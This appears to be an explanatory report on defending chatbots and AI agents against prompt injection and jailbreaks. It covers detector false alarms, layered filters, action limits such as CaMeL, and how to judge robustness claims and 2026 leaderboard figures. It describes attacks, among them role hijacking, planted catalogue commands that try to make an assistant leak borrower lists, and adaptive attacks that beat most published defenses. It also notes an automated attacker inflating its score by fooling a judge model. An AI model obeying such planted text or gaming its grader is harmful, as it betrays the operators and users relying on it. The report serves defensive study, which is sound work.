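Even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones (1% of 999,000), so only about 9% of its alarms are real:

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087

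If the detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless messages, fewer than 2% of the messages it flagged would be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless message in a thousand.

Small tests can't confirm a rate that low. Qin and colleagues' test sets had 500 clean texts per task. Even with no false alarms in 500 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

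What the operator does with an alarm therefore matters as much as the detector. If the library blocks every flagged message, it turns away about ten innocent visitors for each attacker. It could instead send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check, or temporarily disable the bot's tools for that conversation. A false alarm would then cause a short delay or a missing feature, which is easier to justify than a refusal.

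### Reading the answer

A classifier on the model's output can work without identifying the attack that produced it. If the forum template gets the bot to describe how to make a weapon, the classifier can block the description whether the template used a persona, a forged marker or a new trick.

Reading the model's answer also reduces false alarms. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer uses a violent verb, but the answer is clearly about software. When WildGuard read only the request, it wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with fewer than 5% when it also read the answer. But this kind of check adds delay because it has to wait for the model to finish.

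Checking the model's answers did not consistently stop more attacks than checking only the messages sent to it. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 14.1% of the time on average when GuardReasoner checked the answers, and 13.5% when it checked only the messages. One attack that adapted to the model's replies over several turns succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the tools, including all three that checked answers.

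### Three layers and a persona check

Ahmed and colleagues combined several of these defenses into three layers in a chatbot that looks up documents. The first screens the user's message, the second tags each passage by source and scans retrieved documents, and the third checks the answer. They tested the combination with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries.

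| Layers in use | Successful attacks | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Message screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source tags and document scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer checks | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Tags, scan and answer checks | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The framework treats role hijacking as a separate category and checks for it in every layer. Message screening looks for familiar phrases that assign a new role. The source tags come with a rule that only the operator may define the bot's persona. The answer check compares the reply with a sample reply in the intended persona. It converts both to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and sends the reply for review if the distance between the lists exceeds a threshold.

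This is one of the few defenses that monitor the persona directly, but Ahmed and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for the 62 role-hijacking attacks in their test. Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, 7 changed the bot's persona too little to cross the threshold. A stricter threshold would catch more of these but also flag more ordinary variation in tone.

The source tags are ordinary text, so an attacker could imitate them. Another weakness is that the framework ranks retrieved documents above the user. A publisher's record would therefore outrank the library's visitor, although documents are allowed to supply only facts.

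The three layers seem to complement each other. If each layer stopped the same share of the attacks reaching it as it does alone, about 17% of attacks would succeed, but the reported rate is 11.3%. This comparison is fairer than adding up the separate reductions. The layers are supposed to achieve more together than that sum, but their combined reduction is 60.1 percentage points and the separate reductions add up to 79.6.

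The false-alarm rate is harder to believe. Later layers can't release a query that the first layer has already stopped, so the full system should block or alter at least 5.1% of harmless queries, not the reported 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low figure to fewer injections reaching the last layer, but harmless queries contain no injections. They also give two different totals for the attacks they collected, 2,240 and 2,840. They paraphrased each attack with GPT-4o, so versions of the same attack may be in both the training and test sets, which would make the screening look better than it is.

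### Limits on an agent's actions

The remaining defenses assume that some attacks will get through, so they restrict what a hijacked agent can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, running it in an isolated environment, requiring a person's approval for risky actions and keeping a log of what it did. The library's public bot needs the catalogue but not the list of borrowers. Without access to that list, it can't reveal who has overdue books, however convincing the false head librarian is.

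Some designs enforce such limits by tracking where information came from. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, one model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of every value, and checks each action against a policy.

Suppose a librarian asks an assistant to email everyone with an overdue book. The program gets the list of borrowers, looks up each title and sends each person a reminder. If a catalogue record contains a command to forward the list to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a value for the book's title. The program has no step for forwarding the list, and text in the record can't add a step.

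Information-flow control applies the same idea more generally. Every piece of data has a label, such as "untrusted" or "private", and anything computed from several pieces inherits all their restrictions:

label(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

Here ⊔ means the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both inputs. A message that combines a borrower's name with text from a catalogue record is both private and untrusted. The library could forbid the assistant from sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted source. The rule applies whatever the model writes, as long as the labels are correct and every action goes through the check.

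Damianakis and Psounis point out that these guarantees apply only to attacks on the flow of control and data, and that the model can still confuse instructions with data. For example, the catalogue record could supply a false title, and the assistant would put it in the reminder. Strict limits also hinder tasks in which outside text should influence the next step, as when a coding assistant reads a project's README file.

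### Why containment rather than a cure

Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly since late 2025 that prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the architecture of language models, not to a parsing bug that someone could fix. In an SQL injection, by contrast, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and careless software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. Safe encoding does something similar for reserved tokens. But a language model has to interpret a visitor's words in order to answer, and the same process can lead it to follow them as instructions.

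A developer also can't test every possible attack. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens. Most of these are harmless nonsense, but there are too many for any list of forbidden texts to be complete. Better training and detectors can make successful attacks rarer, but an agent that can transfer money or delete files needs protection that still works when those defenses fail.

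Damianakis and Psounis describe a working assumption among practitioners that no behavior of the model can make an agent safe if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The practical response is to remove one of these three. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails could work without access to confidential files or need a person's approval before sending anything.

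### When the text itself is the harm

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish attacks that only produce unsafe text from those that change what an application does. Containment works well against the second kind. If the publisher's record contains an instruction to delete files, the software around the agent can block the deletion. But if the library's bot follows the forum template and explains how to make a weapon, the harm is done once the visitor has read the answer. Removing the bot's access to the catalogue wouldn't help, because it needs no tools to give that answer.

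The library also can't prevent this harm by stopping its bot from producing text, because the bot is there to answer questions. It has to rely on the model's refusals and on classifiers that judge the content, both of which miss some attacks and raise some false alarms. They are therefore the main protection against identity overrides and jailbreak templates aimed at forbidden answers.

Limits on an agent's actions protect whoever sets them, but not necessarily anyone else. A librarian can use them to prevent instructions in a catalogue record from making her assistant act against her interests. They would not have stopped the GTG-1002 attackers, who ran the agent themselves and had no reason to restrict its tools. The model's developer has to recognize such misuse from the requests and the pattern of activity.

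## How can a claim of robustness be tested?

Suppose a company offers the library a filter for its help bot and says that only 1% of attacks get past it. The 1% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated judging rule. The library can't tell much about the filter from this number until it knows who attacked, what they wanted, how many tries they had and who decided whether they succeeded.

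### What goes into the number

An attack success rate is an average over a set of requests, and some requests are much easier to attack than others, so a company could get a low rate just by choosing which task to test. For example, even with Qin and colleagues' strongest prompt layout, planted commands worked far more often on their largest model when it was translating than when it was judging sentiment.

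Results also depend on the version of the model and the safeguards around it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. When they replayed its attacks on several versions of GPT-5, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. In one of their main tests, they also switched off the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, which they note makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. Conversely, if a developer tests a product with all its filters on, the result will overstate how well protected an operator who builds on the bare model will be.

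Someone or something must then judge the results. For an injection, a short program can often check whether the attack worked, for example whether an email was sent. For a jailbreak, the judge is usually another language model, which an attacker can also fool. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe an automated attacker that learned to raise its score by repeating one string. The higher score was little evidence about the defense, so they checked their reported attacks by hand.

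A weak definition of success can undermine a whole study. Wang (2026) reports in *AttackEval* that prompts assigning an unrestricted persona succeeded only 12% of the time against the strongest defense tested, and considers this kind of attack effectively solved for the best models. But 12% is 3 prompts out of 25, and a prompt counted as successful if it got past a filter in a simulated system, even though no model had to obey it. With the filter off, every kind of attack scored 100% by definition. The study's highest rate, 97.6% for a combination of two techniques, comes from a formula that combines their separate rates to get 86.6%, then adds a bonus of about 11 points for how well the techniques complement each other.

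### A failed refusal and a useful answer

The simplest way to score a jailbreak is to count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. This can overstate the danger, because a model that stops refusing may still produce nothing useful, as Llama often did when Zhong and Li pushed it toward a compliant persona. This method also counts harmless answers as successful attacks, including those Llama gave instead of refusals after Lu and colleagues steered it toward the Assistant.

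A stricter rule is to score the content of the answer. The jailbreak part of GPT-Red's training does this with a rubric that measures how close an answer comes to the most harmful possible one for that request. Wallace and colleagues also reject attacks in which the attacker's text already contains the forbidden material and only asks for something like a translation, since the user would learn nothing new.

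The stricter rule gives better evidence of danger, but it is harder to apply. A judge can recognize a refusal without knowing any chemistry, but only an expert, or a model with an expert's knowledge, can decide whether a set of instructions would work. The two rules can give very different rates for the same answers, so testers should report refusals and useful harmful answers separately.

### No successes in 100 attempts

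Suppose the company tried 100 attacks on its filter and none got through. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test leaves open, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If 100 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A good shortcut for estimating this upper limit when no attempt succeeds is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

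A low rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. A filter with this weakness would still have a 13% chance of getting through the company's test with a perfect score.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the success rate over many tries can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. The 2% might come from one request in fifty that always works and 49 that never do, in which case trying again is pointless. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than predicted. A hundred rewordings of one jailbreak template are closer to one test than to a hundred. Measuring success after 1, 10 and 50 tries is better than calculating it from the rate for a single try.

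### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure resistance only to the attacks it contains. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 24 cells, four attacker goals by six layers of defense that an attack might bypass. Three widely used benchmarks cover at most six of the cells. HarmBench tests jailbreaks, using 18 methods and 510 harmful behaviors. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test commands planted in what an agent reads, and share no cell with HarmBench. Five of the 24 cells contain no attack from the published papers, which makes the gap in coverage a little smaller. Still, a perfect score on AgentDojo doesn't show whether the student can talk the library's bot out of a refusal.

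Damianakis and Psounis used the six PIAtlas classes to look for gaps in how the attack texts are built. They compared 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks with a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The contestants could revise their attacks against live defenses, which included classifiers, marked text and a language model acting as judge.

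| Class | Curated benchmarks | LLMail-Inject sample |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |

The contestants imitated trusted formats about twice as often as the benchmark templates do and disguised their text far more often. A defense that does well on the benchmarks has therefore been tested against a different mix of attacks from the one contestants used when their attempts were being blocked.

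Four common agent benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) contain no scenario framing attacks, the class that includes identity override. A defense could get a perfect score on all four without being tested on text that tells the model it is someone else.

These percentages show how often each technique appears, not how dangerous it is. The curated ones reflect what researchers chose to write. ASB alone supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and without it the share with scenario framing would rise from 14% to about 24%. The competition figures include failed attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their goal. A technique that appears in 4% of attempts could still work best, or do the most damage when it works.

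The low figure for scenario framing in LLMail-Inject is also poor evidence about personas in chatbots. The contestants were strangers writing to someone else's assistant, so they had good reason to imitate a trusted source and hide from the filters. The student in the library's chat is already the user, and the bot is supposed to take instructions from him. He also wants the bot to write something it would normally refuse, while an email attacker wants an assistant to act on a planted command. A persona may work well for the student even if it works poorly for the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis say that their finding rests on one competition and needs repeating on others. Their sample also combines several scenarios and levels of defense.

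### Attackers who adapt

A defense can also fail against a familiar kind of attack if the attacker adapts it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with such adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

The twelve defenses cover much of what developers and operators currently use. Three change the prompt, including Spotlighting and repeating the user's request. Three train the model: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and a method against jailbreaks called Circuit Breakers. Four are detectors, and the last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from a reported figure of about 2% to 96%, so its good results there are weak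 evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

For eight configurations on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues give the success rates of one fixed attack template and of a program that revised its text up to 800 times per scenario:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
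| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated user request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A company that tested its filter with this attack on that model could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, even if the filter did nothing.

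The table only partly supports Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. The conclusion fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. The size of this gain is uncertain because they ran the search only once per scenario and say that runs vary a lot. PIGuard did about as well on GPT-5 Mini and best of all on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed 39% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

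In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, contestants together broke all 29 scenarios that the program also tried, while the program broke 69% of them. Yet for most combinations of model and defense, fewer than one submission in ten succeeded. (The published tables show 0.0% for a few combinations. If contestants beat every challenge, as claimed, rounding must have hidden some successes.) The rate per submission can also mislead when used to compare defenses. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place than without it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the two challenges probably drew people with different skill or persistence.

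These tests deliberately favored the attacker, who could sometimes see a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take, so their success rates are poor predictions of how often the library's visitors would succeed. The rates also mainly concern injections, since only two of the twelve defenses are aimed at jailbreaks.

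The study shows that a low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence of robustness, particularly when the defense's developers chose the list. It doesn't show that every defense breaks, since it left out CaMeL and similar designs, which lock an agent's plan before it reads outside text. It excluded them because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

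### Figures from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public prompt injection competition. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes. The organizers gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI.

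OpenAI then used the same competition to test GPT-5.6, which it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Two other groups have published comparisons between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in late 2026 that covers prompt injection and other risks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

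| Who tested | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Injections by people, counted per attempt | 0.5% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | The competition's human attacks, replayed on GPT-5.6 | None succeeded |
| OpenAI | New attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios, without outside safeguards | Under 4% succeeded on GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
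| FAR.AI | Cost of a reliable jailbreak, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under $300 each; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held |
| Gray Swan | Injections, counted as a success if any of 15 attacks worked | 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

GPT-5.6's results are perfect, very good or mediocre depending on the row. The perfect score comes from old attacks that people wrote against other models. The result under 4% is more informative because GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks. But that result is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker might do considerably better. GPT-Red may also miss weaknesses that a new attacker would find, because its earlier attacks helped train the model. The lowest scores come from attacks that OpenAI selected for being hard, and OpenAI cautions that ambiguous cases and grading errors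 keep any model from reaching 100% on some of its tests.

OpenAI concedes in *GPT-Red* (2026), its public summary of this work, that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the scores are now too high to reveal much. Damianakis and Psounis describe early results that support this. Their adaptive attacker, tried on models including GPT-6 Sol, succeeded about as often per attempt as GPT-Red does on its targets, but it broke a high share of tasks at least once. They give no exact figures yet.

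The competition and the tracker are also hard to compare because they report attack success over different numbers of attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would add up to about 7% over 15 attempts, so a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks may well be the better result. Google's models were worst in the competition and best on the tracker, but these were different models in different tests, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the models improved.

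FAR.AI's measure avoids part of this problem because the price includes all the failed attempts an attacker has to pay for. It is also the most relevant of these measures for jailbreak templates, although only the first attacker pays to develop a template and everyone else can copy it for free. A model that "held" withstood the methods FAR.AI used, but someone may still be able to break it. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan likewise found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

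A low attack success rate can also just mean that a model refuses too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. It also helps to report results separately for each type of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, has separate sections for jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns, and prompt injections. None of the headline figures in the table isolates identity overrides, so they don't show how the library's bot would respond to the student.

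### What a credible claim should state

Before the library relies on the company's figure of 1%, the company should be able to state at least the following:

- The exact model and version it tested, the date, and which safeguards outside the model were switched on.
- The requests and kinds of attack it used, including whether any of them assigned a new identity or imitated a role marker.
- What the attackers knew about the filter, and whether they could see the results and try again.
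- The number of attempts, the success rate for a single try and after many tries, and an upper limit on the true rate if no attack succeeded.
- Who or what judged the answers, how often a person checked those judgments, and how many answers were useful to an attacker rather than merely not refusals.
- The results of the same attacks without the filter.
- How many harmless requests the filter blocked, and how many ordinary tasks the bot still completed.
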